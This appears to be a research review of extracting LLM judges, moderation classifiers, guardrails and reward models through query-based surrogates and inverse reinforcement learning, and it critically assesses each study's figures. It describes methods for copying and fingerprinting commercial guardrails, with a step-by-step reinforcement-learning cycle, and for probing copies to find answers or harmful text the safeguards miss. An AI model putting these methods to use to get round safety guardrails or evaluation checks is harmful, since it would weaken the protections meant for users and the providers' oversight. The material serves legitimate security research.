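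The baseline is also weaker than it could be because it splits its queries among three formats. A copier who only wants to predict winners could spend the whole budget on comparisons. When the researchers tried this with 600 random comparisons, the surrogate agreed with GPT-5.4 on 83.2% of Alpaca pairs, six points better than JudgeStealer, and on 75.3% of GPT4All pairs, three points worse. But this surrogate was nearly useless for scoring, with 2.5% of its Alpaca scores exactly right. JudgeStealer's strength is that one copy handles all three formats tolerably well.

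The 600 scores contain at most about 2,000 bits of information, so the surrogate must have learned most of what makes a good answer before it was trained on them. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the surrogate agreed with each victim before that training, so it is hard to say how much of the 77% is due to copying. The victims also applied a generic prompt that the researchers had written. A company's private rubric with unusual standards could be harder to copy, because the surrogate's earlier training would help less.

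### Bigger surrogates, bigger budgets and explanations

A copier who can't afford more queries can use a larger surrogate. Sun and colleagues copied GPT-5.4 with Qwen3 models of six sizes:

| Surrogate's parameters | Same score (Alpaca) | Same ranking (Alpaca) | Same winner (Alpaca) | Same winner (GPT4All) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 30.0% | 52.5% | 80.4% | 77.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 61.1% | 76.9% | 77.4% |
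| 4 billion | 43.4% | 68.8% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| 8 billion | 45.4% | 71.4% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| 14 billion | 49.9% | 74.1% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| 32 billion | 49.8% | 77.7% | 90.4% | 85.7% |

Larger surrogates copy the judge better, but the gains are uneven. Agreement on pairs rises by about ten points between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then changes little on Alpaca and falls slightly on GPT4All, while rankings keep improving with size. Even the largest surrogate gives exactly the same score as the judge only half the time. Its agreement on pairs is about as high as the 88.7% agreement between a judge's own scores and its direct comparisons, so there may not be much left to gain from converted labels.

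The researchers also varied the query budget from 0.5% to 10% of the available questions. With the smallest budget, which would be about 270 scores for a pool of 18,000 questions, the surrogate picked the same winner as GPT-5.4 in over 70% of pairs and came within a point of its score about half the time. Extra queries improved the surrogate's comparisons and rankings more than its scores.

When GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning before each score and the 1.7-billion-parameter surrogate learned from both, JudgeStealer's agreement on Alpaca pairs rose from 77.1% to 87.7%. The random-querying baseline rose from 56.3% to 85.2%, which cut JudgeStealer's lead from 20.8 percentage points to 2.5. Some of the gain may have come from reasoning making GPT-5.4's verdicts more predictable, rather than from the text of the explanations. Still, a provider that returns only a score gives a copier less to learn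 from than one that also returns its reasoning.

### What JudgeStealer didn't test

Sun and colleagues trained and tested every surrogate on questions from Alpaca or GPT4All, with answers from the same pool of models. They don't describe how they separated the test questions from the training questions, and they report no results for surrogates trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The agreement figures therefore apply to material similar to the training data, and they report no measurements for the strange or manipulative answers that an attacker would try.

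The researchers also didn't use any of the copies. They warn that attackers could use copies to weaken safety and moderation services, but they didn't search a copy for exploitable answers and try them on the victim, or train a language model against a copy.

### Copying GPT-4's judgments before it was an attack

Researchers commonly used the same basic procedure well before JudgeStealer. GPT-4 was a good judge, but it was expensive and its provider could change it at any time, so academic groups collected its verdicts and trained open models to reproduce them.

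In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected answers to 105,000 questions from 11 open models, then had GPT-4 score a pair of answers to each question and explain its scores. They trained open models on 100,000 of these judgments, which cost about $4,000. The largest copy agreed with GPT-4 on 90.06% of the roughly 5,000 held-out pairs. Some of the test labels may not be purely GPT-4's, because the researchers also checked and re-annotated that set to match human preferences.

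Their results show how far a larger surrogate can make up for a smaller budget:

| Judgments used for training | 7-billion-parameter copy | 13-billion-parameter copy | 33-billion-parameter copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.87% | 80.61% | 85.38% |
| 10,000 | 78.89% | 83.19% | 87.49% |
| 30,000 | 81.43% | 84.39% | 88.84% |
| 100,000 | 83.71% | 85.87% | 90.06% |

With 3,500 judgments, which would have cost about $140, the largest model came closer to GPT-4 than the smallest did with all 100,000.

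The study also includes a baseline, which JudgeStealer lacks. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model not trained on these judgments, agreed with GPT-4 on 73.83% of the pairs. The smallest copy with the smallest training set scored only two points higher, so most of its agreement could have come from general competence at judging, but the 90% figure is much harder to explain without copying.

JudgeLM aimed to improve on GPT-4's judging rather than copy it exactly. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 85.82% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. JudgeLM trained its models on both orders, and the 33-billion-parameter version reached 91.36%. This helps a researcher who wants a good judge, but the copy does not fully reproduce GPT-4's sensitivity to answer order, which an attacker might have wanted to study.

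Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained *Prometheus* to judge responses by whatever rubric a user supplied. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand and used GPT-4 to generate from them a training set of 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 instructions and 100,000 responses with feedback. For each response, they told GPT-4 to write one that deserved a given score, with feedback to match, rather than asking it to score an existing response. Prometheus therefore learned what GPT-4 writes when asked for a response that deserves a particular score, which isn't quite the same as how GPT-4 scores responses.

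Like Sun and colleagues, they found that explanations help. They measured the correlation between the copy's scores and GPT-4's, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. A seven-billion-parameter version reached 0.860 on rubrics it had seen in training. Without GPT-4's written feedback in the training data, the correlation was only 0.668.

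Researchers used the two largest collections to train reward models. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts and sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated all 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, producing slightly over a million scores. The researchers turned these scores into about 340,000 comparisons and trained a reward model called UltraRM.

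Nectar, from a group at Berkeley, is larger still. It has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The seven responses to each prompt form 21 pairs, which gives 3.8 million comparisons in total. In *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe Nectar as a ranking dataset labelled by GPT-4. They used it for their Starling reward model and language model, and released the reward model under a non-commercial licence.

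Cui and colleagues measured UltraRM's accuracy against human preferences rather than its fidelity to GPT-4, which suited their aim of building a useful reward model. A version trained only on GPT-4's scores agreed with people on an average of 66.8% of pairs across four datasets, and adding human data raised this to 71.0%. Although the collection contains a million of GPT-4's scores, the results provide little evidence of how closely a reward model can follow its teacher.

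### Newer copies of newer judges

*SRR-Judge* (2026) describes distillation as a central strategy for building compact judges. For *How2Everything* (2026), a project on step-by-step instructions, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 73,000 of GPT-5's judgments about whether a procedure written by a language model contained a failure. The trained model agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of a separate test set and with the majority of human raters on 80.5%. At GPT-5's cost of about $15 per 7,000 examples, the training labels would have cost roughly $160. Yes/no judgments about one kind of text are much easier to copy than ten-point scores for any text, which helps explain the high agreement.

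Cost is the usual motive for copying. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a system for checking the quality of search results, built a judge on OpenAI's o3 and distilled it into an eight-billion-parameter model. The original cost 92 times as much to run, and the cheaper copy made it possible to grade tens of millions of results a day. *SAGE* evaluated the copy by its agreement with people, as Cui and colleagues had done.

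*Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes a different kind of copy, made by asking a language model to write its judging criteria as short Python programs. Each program takes a question and a response and returns a score. People can read these programs, unlike a neural network's weights. However, the method captures the criteria a model can put into code when asked, which may differ from those that determine its verdicts.

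Technically, none of this differs much from the grading queries that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

### How the copies do on unfamiliar material

Because the open judges are public, other researchers could test them on material unlike their training data. The results are much worse than the headline figures.

Kim and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, Prometheus, had a correlation of about 0.86 with GPT-4's scores on test questions made by the same process as its training data, but only about 0.47 on three outside collections of questions. When GPT-4 scored those collections twice, its two sets of scores had a correlation of between 0.84 and 0.95, so randomness in GPT-4's scoring explains only a small part of the drop. The researchers suggest that the drop occurred because their training instructions were long and detailed, while the outside questions were short.

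*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared four open judges, including JudgeLM and Prometheus, with a later version of GPT-4. Each open judge did well on its own test set and in its own format. Prometheus, which was trained to give scores, chose the right winner in only 24.6% of JudgeLM's test pairs when asked to compare two answers. It reached 54.2% when the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores.

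The most revealing test used pairs in which one answer was correct and the other was wrong but looked better, for example because it was longer or more fluent. Guessing would get half right. On four sets of such pairs, the seven-billion-parameter JudgeLM got between 23.1% and 46.8%, while GPT-4 got between 64.2% and 76.6%. On one set the scores were 26.1% and 76.6%, so the two models must have disagreed on more than half of the pairs. The copy's fidelity to this version of GPT-4 was therefore below 50% on that set, although it had scored 82.4% on its own test set. The copy had apparently learned GPT-4's tendency to prefer polished answers, but not how to check whether they were right.

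A search for weaknesses in this JudgeLM would quickly find fluent but wrong answers that JudgeLM overrates, but GPT-4 would reject most of them.

These judges are small and old, and current surrogates may hold up better. But *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that every judge it tested lost some performance on questions that weren't in its training data.

Huang and colleagues also trained three judges, two from the language model Vicuna and one from DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of model. The three agreed closely with one another, scoring 83 to 85 on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, but each scored only about 65 against GPT-4. A copier who trained several surrogates like these to save queries, and trusted them wherever they agreed, would often have accepted an answer that GPT-4 didn't give.

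## How faithfully have moderation classifiers been copied?

When researchers copied text classifiers they had trained themselves, the copies agreed with the originals about 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the task and the query budget. Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for a dedicated commercial moderation service, such as OpenAI's or Microsoft's. The nearest attempt is a 2025 study of the guardrails in ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Its headline figure of over 92% comes from a questionnaire about values, so it doesn't show whether the copies block the same messages as the originals.

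### Copying classifiers with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed that copying a model doesn't require realistic text. They trained a large version of BERT for several tasks, including judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, and answering yes/no questions about a passage. None of the tasks was content moderation, but a sentiment classifier, like a moderation classifier, takes a text and returns probabilities for a few labels.

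The copier also started from the public version of BERT but had none of the victim's training data. The queries were random strings of words in one version of the attack and text from Wikipedia in the other. The copier sent as many queries as the victim's training data had examples, except in the last row of the table. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices for similar services.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Agreement, random words | Agreement, Wikipedia text | Agreement, Wikipedia text and labels only |
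|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 67,349 | $62 | 92.8% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Relation between two sentences | 392,702 | $388 | 80.4% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| Yes/no questions | 9,427 | $5 | training failed | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Yes/no questions, larger budget | 471,350 | $516 | not reported | 84.7% | not reported |

The last column shows agreement when the victim returned only its chosen label, without probabilities. Agreement barely changed, so a service that returns only a flag isn't much harder to copy at these budgets.

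Realistic text matters more when queries are scarce. With a tenth of the sentiment queries, a surrogate trained on Wikipedia sentences labelled 89.6% of reviews correctly, compared with 75.9% for one trained on random words. With budgets of a few hundred queries, Dai and colleagues found that random words did not work well.

In the sentiment results, the best surrogate also repeated about three quarters of the victim's mistakes. The victim was wrong on 6.9% of reviews and the surrogate on 8.6%, a total of 15.5%. They disagreed on 5.1%, and exactly one of them was wrong each time. Subtracting these disagreements leaves 10.4%, which counts every shared mistake twice, so both were wrong on 5.2% of reviews. Any classifier would probably find some of these reviews hard, so copying doesn't explain all of the overlap.

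Another experiment by Krishna and colleagues helps distinguish copying from general competence. They trained five question-answering models that differed only in their random starting point, and measured how much their answers overlapped on a scale from 0 to 100. The "surrogate and victim" column gives the overlap for copies of a model of the same kind.

| Questions | Five separately trained models | Surrogate and victim |
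|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| Garbled questions about Wikipedia passages | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Random words | 41.2 | 50.5 |

The surrogate matched its victim on ordinary questions almost as closely as a retrained version of the victim would. Strange inputs matter most to an attacker, and on those the surrogate was only six to nine points closer to the victim than a model trained without the victim's answers, even though the surrogate had been trained on inputs of the same kind.

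### Copying a prompted hate-speech detector

Dai and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to detect hate speech, a task closer to real moderation, and copied its classifications. With about 1,531 queries, their most faithful surrogate agreed with GPT-3.5 on 85.4% of test sentences. The same kind of surrogate reached only 59.8% when the queries were random Wikipedia sentences. Both figures are the best of ten runs, so a typical copy would have been less faithful.

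The surrogate, a 355-million-parameter version of the language model RoBERTa, labelled 79.5% of the sentences correctly, compared with 83.3% for GPT-3.5. If the surrogate's accuracy and agreement figures come from the same run, it repeated about two thirds of GPT-3.5's mistakes. A small model can therefore learn much of a far larger model's behaviour on a narrow yes/no task.

### The attack on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3

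In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to copy the guardrails of three commercial chat systems, in what they describe as the first study of its kind. Their surrogate was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used a collection of 4,000 prompts for jailbreaks, which try to talk a model into breaking its rules, and another of 5,000 for prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions. They set aside 400 prompts from the first collection and 800 from the second for testing.

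The attack repeats a cycle:

1. The surrogate writes replies to a batch of prompts.
2. The victim rates each reply on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the surrogate so that its replies earn higher ratings.
4. The attacker compares the surrogate's replies with the victim's own replies and picks out the prompts where they differ most.
5. The surrogate writes new prompts by combining or varying these, and the attacker adds them to the training set.

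The last two steps concentrate the query budget on cases the surrogate still gets wrong, much as active learning does.

The victim rates replies using a rubric that the researchers wrote. The rubric rewards refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones well, and resembling the reply the victim would have given. The surrogate therefore learns how the victim rates replies, which may differ from what the victim's guardrail would block.

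The researchers also tried training the surrogate directly on the victim's replies, which show more of what the guardrail does. Reinforcement learning scored better in 17 of 18 comparisons on their measure of how harmful the surrogate's replies were.

### What the 92% measures

Yao and colleagues report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API costs. They measured the rate with a multiple-choice test covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. On F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, the surrogates trained on jailbreaks scored between 0.930 for DeepSeek and 0.951 for ChatGPT.

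Two systems can give the same answers about honesty or fairness and still block different messages. Developers also train most chat models to express broadly similar values, so Llama might have closely matched the victims even before the attack. Yao and colleagues don't report that earlier score, so we can't tell how much of the 92% came from copying.

They also compared how harmful the victims' and surrogates' replies to the test prompts were. This comparison is more relevant because it concerns what the systems do with hostile prompts. Three other models, including Meta's moderation classifier LlamaGuard and OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated the replies. Lower scores mean safer replies.

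| Victim and test set | LlamaGuard: victim | LlamaGuard: surrogate | GPT-4o: victim | GPT-4o: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, jailbreaks | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek, jailbreaks | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3, jailbreaks | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT, injections | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.528 | 0.470 |
| DeepSeek, injections | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
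| Qwen3, injections | 0.213 | 0.253 | 0.570 | 0.560 |

On jailbreaks, LlamaGuard's score for the copy of ChatGPT was eight times its score for ChatGPT, so the copy evidently let through much that ChatGPT would have blocked.

On injections, GPT-4o rated all three surrogates as safer than their victims. Yao and colleagues count lower scores as better throughout, which would make sense if the goal were a safe chatbot. But a copy that is stricter than its victim is also unfaithful, and an attacker who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the victim blocks certain messages.

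Even identical average scores wouldn't prove that a copy was faithful, because the victim and the surrogate could give harmful replies to different prompts. The study doesn't report how often the two refused the same prompts, which would be the obvious measure of fidelity.

It does report the surrogates' accuracy at telling malicious prompts from harmless ones, which ranged from 83.8% to 90.0%. The copy of ChatGPT caught 85% of malicious prompts in the jailbreak collection and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless ones. Surrogates trained on one collection and tested on the other were only about two to six points less accurate than those trained on the matching collection. The open judges in the previous section did much worse on unfamiliar material. But the correct answers here appear to be the collections' own labels rather than the victims' decisions, so these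 figures don't measure how faithfully the surrogates copied the victims.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion in other studies too. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compared six ways of extracting language models and found that their ranking depended on whether it measured capability, fidelity or repetition.

### A formula that appears upside down

Yao and colleagues track the surrogate's training with a quantity they call learning progress. They define it in terms of the toxicity scores T of the victim, the surrogate and the base model, which is presumably the surrogate before training:

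learning progress = (T(victim) − T(base)) / (T(surrogate) − T(base)).

Suppose the base model scores 0.7 and the victim 0.5. A surrogate that scores 0.6 is halfway to the victim's score, but the formula gives −0.2 / −0.1 = 2. The result falls to 1 as the surrogate catches up with the victim. At the start of training, when the surrogate still scores 0.7, the formula requires division by zero.

The reported values move in the opposite direction. For ChatGPT on injections, with GPT-4o as the rater, learning progress rises from 0.73 after 120 training iterations to 1.0 after 600. Inverting the fraction gives 0.5 for the halfway surrogate and fits this rise, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

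A ratio of 1.0 means that the surrogate and victim have equal toxicity scores, whichever score is the numerator, but the table gives 0.470 for the surrogate and 0.528 for ChatGPT. The researchers may have capped the ratio at 1 or taken the two results from different stages of training. The claim that the surrogate fully caught up with ChatGPT rests on this one average.

The $85 is also a figure for API use alone. The researchers ran their experiments on a server with four professional graphics cards.

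### Whose refusals did the copies learn?

Yao and colleagues don't separate a classifier's refusals from the language model's own, so their surrogates learned a mixture.

The classifier may account for the smaller share of that mixture. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted refusals from the classifier and the language model separately in systems they ran themselves. When an open text classifier received the attacks as an attacker would send them, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. The language model produced the rest, so anyone trying to copy the classifier from the system's refusals would have learned mostly from the language model's behavior.

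Outsiders can often tell whether a refusal came from the moderation classifier or from the model itself. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) did so from a system's observable behaviour, such as its timing and wording, with an average F1 score of 98%. A more careful version of the attack could therefore train on the classifier's decisions alone.

Dedicated moderation services would make a cleaner test, because they return their own verdicts and researchers could count how often a copy matches them. The number of queries needn't be an obstacle. Krishna and colleagues used 67,349 queries for their sentiment classifier, and the same number would take about two weeks at OpenAI's free limit of 5,000 requests a day.

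Yao and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious patterns of queries, withholding or obscuring answers to risky ones, and changing the guardrail's policy over time, but they didn't test any of these defences.

### Identifying a guardrail instead of copying it

Some developers use a public guardrail, and an attacker who finds out which one can download it. The third version of LlamaGuard had 335,571 downloads in March 2025, according to *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

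Yang and colleagues developed a test for whether a chat system uses a particular guardrail. The test uses the different mistakes that guardrails make. They generated prompts that one guardrail wrongly flags and others let through, then checked whether the system refused those prompts about as often as that guardrail would.

They tried to detect four guardrails, WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard, in systems built on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. For each language model they tested eleven set-ups, one with no guardrail and ten with different ones. The test gave the right answer every time, whether the guardrail checked the user's messages or the model's replies. It also made no errors on 36 systems that combined guardrails at both stages in various ways.

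The test also detected LlamaGuard in two versions of Aegis, which other developers had made by training LlamaGuard further. An attacker may therefore be able to identify the public guardrail that a company has customised. That guardrail wouldn't be an exact copy of the company's version, but it would be a much better starting point than a general language model.

Yang and colleagues tested only guardrails with public weights. They left out rule-based filters and described identifying a fully proprietary guardrail as a harder problem. A provider could also use their method to check whether someone else is running its guardrail without permission.

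### Predicting a guardrail's mistakes

Records of what a guardrail allowed and blocked can also help the company that runs it. If the company has promised not to read its customers' messages, it may know what the guardrail decided but be unable to check whether the decisions were right. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, trained or prompted separate models to estimate whether each decision was correct. These models receive the message and the decision, but no information about the guardrail's internal workings.

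The researchers used 13 public datasets with known correct labels. They held out each dataset in turn and developed the evaluator on the other 12, so they always tested it on unfamiliar material. Three open guardrails stood in for closed commercial ones. The first column of figures shows each guardrail's accuracy, which is also how often someone would be right by trusting all its decisions. The other two columns show how often the best evaluators correctly judged whether a guardrail's decision was right.

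| Guardrail | Trusting every decision | Best prompted evaluator (GPT-5.4) | Best fine-tuned evaluator (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% |

GPT-5.4 did about equally well with all three guardrails after seeing only ten labelled examples. This suggests that it mostly classified messages by its own criteria rather than learning how a particular guardrail classifies them.

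The evaluators' probabilities were unreliable. Even in the best case, an evaluator's confidence differed from how often the guardrail was right by about 20 percentage points on average. The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions by trustworthiness. If a company accepted only the most trustworthy decisions and tolerated errors in 10% of them, the best evaluators would let it accept between 24% and 36% of all decisions, and it could send the rest to a stronger, more expensive check.

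An evaluator of this kind needs the guardrail's decision as an input and cannot predict it, so it is not a surrogate. But anyone who can query a guardrail can collect the same messages and decisions, and the labelled datasets are public. An attacker could use this data to learn which kinds of harmful text a guardrail tends to miss.

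## Can a reward be inferred from a model trained on it?

Developers who keep a reward model private may still release the chat models they train on it. This training makes highly scored responses more likely and poorly scored ones less likely, so comparing a chat model with its earlier version reveals something about the scores. In theory, anyone who knew both versions' exact probabilities could calculate the difference in reward between any two responses, but companies with closed models withhold most of the information this requires. Researchers have had some success with a rougher method that uses only samples of text, though they have tested it on small open models.

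### From rewards to probabilities and back

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard goal of preference training, which is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is a prompt and y is a response to it;
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the response;
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training answers x with y;
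- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training;
- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the responses that the model in training produces;
- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become less alike. Developers penalise it partly because a reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

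For a single prompt, the goal is to maximise the sum, over all responses, of π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot increase the sum. This is true only if r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] has the same value, c(x), for every response. Rearranging gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / exp(c(x)/β).

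Probabilities must add up to 1, so exp(c(x)/β) equals the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Rafailov and colleagues call this sum Z(x). Substituting β log Z(x) for c(x) gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is infeasible to compute for a real language model because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

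Suppose preference training changes the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt as follows:

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| B | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

The difference in reward is r(A) − r(B) = β(log 2 − log 0.5) = β log 4, or about 1.39β. If β is 0.5, A scores 0.69 points higher than B, which means a 67% chance that a rater prefers A under the Bradley-Terry model. B is still the more likely response after training, so someone who saw only the trained model would wrongly rank B higher. Someone who had the models from before and after training but didn't know β could tell that A scores higher, but not by how much.

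Rafailov and colleagues use the formula to avoid training a reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model until β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] fits the recorded preferences. A chat model trained this way has no separate reward model to copy, but this expression serves as its reward model.

They also prove that two rewards lead to the same trained model if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. An attacker therefore can't use the formula to recover the overall level of the scores for a prompt, but doesn't need that level to rank the responses to it.

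### What a commercial API withholds

To use the formula, an attacker needs the finished model's probability for any text they choose. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The OpenAI models that still return token log-probabilities give only the 20 highest at each position, so an attacker cannot exactly score a response that contains any token outside the top 20. That rules out many of the unusual responses an attacker would want to test.

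The attacker also needs the reference model, which companies with closed models rarely offer. Another public model is a poor substitute. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out that the log-ratio of almost any two models can be read as a reward that would turn one into the other. They calculated a weighted version of it for Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, using a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last. Llama was not made by training Gemma on such a reward, so a ratio between unrelated models mostly reflects differences in their developers' choices.

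Finally, the formula is exact only if the finished model is the best possible solution to a single objective. Outsiders can't check how close training came to that point, and developers usually train in several stages with different aims. Suppose a pretrained model π0 becomes π1 after one stage and π2 after another. The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

log(π2/π0) = log(π1/π0) + log(π2/π1).

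If each stage reached its own optimum, the total is r1/β1 + r2/β2 plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. An attacker who has only the first and last models recovers this total but cannot separate the two rewards. A stage with a weaker penalty has a smaller β, so its reward counts for more in the total.

Training stages that don't use a reward model also contribute to the reward that can be inferred. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses, and *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) shows that this can also be described as learning a reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a reward for each token by comparing a fine-tuned model with an earlier checkpoint. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) assumes a single reward that mixes correctness, helpfulness and human preferences, which fairly describes what an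 attacker would get.

Developers of open models often publish both the pretrained and the finished versions, so anyone can calculate the ratios. But the ratios are noisy. A token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a trillion under the other has a log-ratio of 6.9, although either model would almost never write it. Christian and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. This suits a study of ordinary behaviour, but it would hide the rare responses in which an attacker might find flaws.

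Rewards calculated from ratios can also depend too much on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models and preference data, one with a separate scoring head and one that scored responses by the log-ratio. The log-ratio models were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, though they did as well or better on mathematics and code. These models learned directly from preferences, so the ratios of a chat model trained on a separate reward model might behave differently.

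### Inferring a reward from samples

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, so it doesn't need the model's output probabilities. Roboticists have long used it to work out what an expert is trying to achieve. Researchers who apply it to language models typically collect a model's responses to the same prompts before and after preference training, then fit a reward that scores the later responses higher.

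In the table above, response A is twice as common after training as before, so someone guessing which version wrote it should give two-to-one odds on the later version. For B, the odds are two to one on the earlier version. A network trained to make such guesses can therefore learn the ratios in the formula without seeing any probabilities.

However, it learns them only for the kinds of text that the models write. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its log-ratio favoured the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct route itself, so samples from it would not have revealed that preference.

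Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt with two small Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a known toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to infer that reward. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

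These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity. The inferred rewards did slightly better than the original one, so they must sometimes have disagreed with it. The researchers also appear to have fitted the inferred rewards to comments already labelled as toxic or non-toxic, which stood in for the "perfect demonstrations" of an ideally trained model. If so, the results partly show how well a small model can learn to classify toxicity.

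Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.38% before preference training, 6.71% after training on the original reward and 6.15% after training on the inferred one. The larger model also gave similar results with both rewards, but this is weak evidence because even the original reward only reduced its probability of toxic output from 23.65% to 22.16%.

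### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the reward models for the smaller model classified comments about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80, but assigned them very different rewards. Some penalised toxic comments heavily, while others gave large rewards to harmless ones. The researchers see this variety as useful because a developer can choose the version that suits a task, but an attacker who wants to know how one particular reward model behaves can't choose freely among them.

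Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as the unknown baseline reward for each prompt. The rest comes from limited samples. Suppose preference training made a model's replies politer and shorter. A reward for politeness, a reward for brevity and any mixture of the two would explain the samples about equally well. These rewards differ on replies that are long and polite or short and rude, which may be rare in the samples.

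The language model a surrogate is built on may influence which explanation it learns. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked words about relationships higher. The difference persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards instead of one. The range narrows with more pairs of responses and stays wide for text unlike the samples, so the user can tell which scores not to trust. A model trained on a reward from the first of five rounds of data learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did. The method worked less well for helpfulness, where the inferred reward picked out the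 trained model's response in only about 73% of pairs. Increasing the language model's size from one billion to eight billion parameters barely helped.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. It used 20,000 pairs for each of several small models. A model retrained on the reward inferred this way produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward.

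Their results also show that accuracy and fidelity can diverge. The version that classified text best had an F1 score of 0.802, compared with 0.760 for the ordinary method it was based on. But its reward scores were further from the true reward (0.822 compared with 0.709, where 0 is a perfect match).

### The closest reconstruction so far

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a reward can be recovered from samples. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models, including UltraRM, then tried to reconstruct each reward. For every prompt, they mixed one response from the trained model with four from the earlier version, and a network with 98 million parameters learned to identify the trained model's response.

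The reconstructed rewards gave the higher score to the same response as the originals in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. The top tenth of responses under each reconstructed reward overlapped with the top tenth under the original by 88.9% to 93.2%. This overlap matters to an attacker because training pushes a model towards high-scoring responses. GPT-4 preferred the responses of new models trained on the reconstructed rewards to those of the originally trained models 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

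Agreement depended on the number of contrasting pairs:

| Pairs | Agreement with the original reward |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 80.2% |
| 10,000 | 84.1% |
| 25,000 | 86.5% |
| 50,000 | 87.8% |
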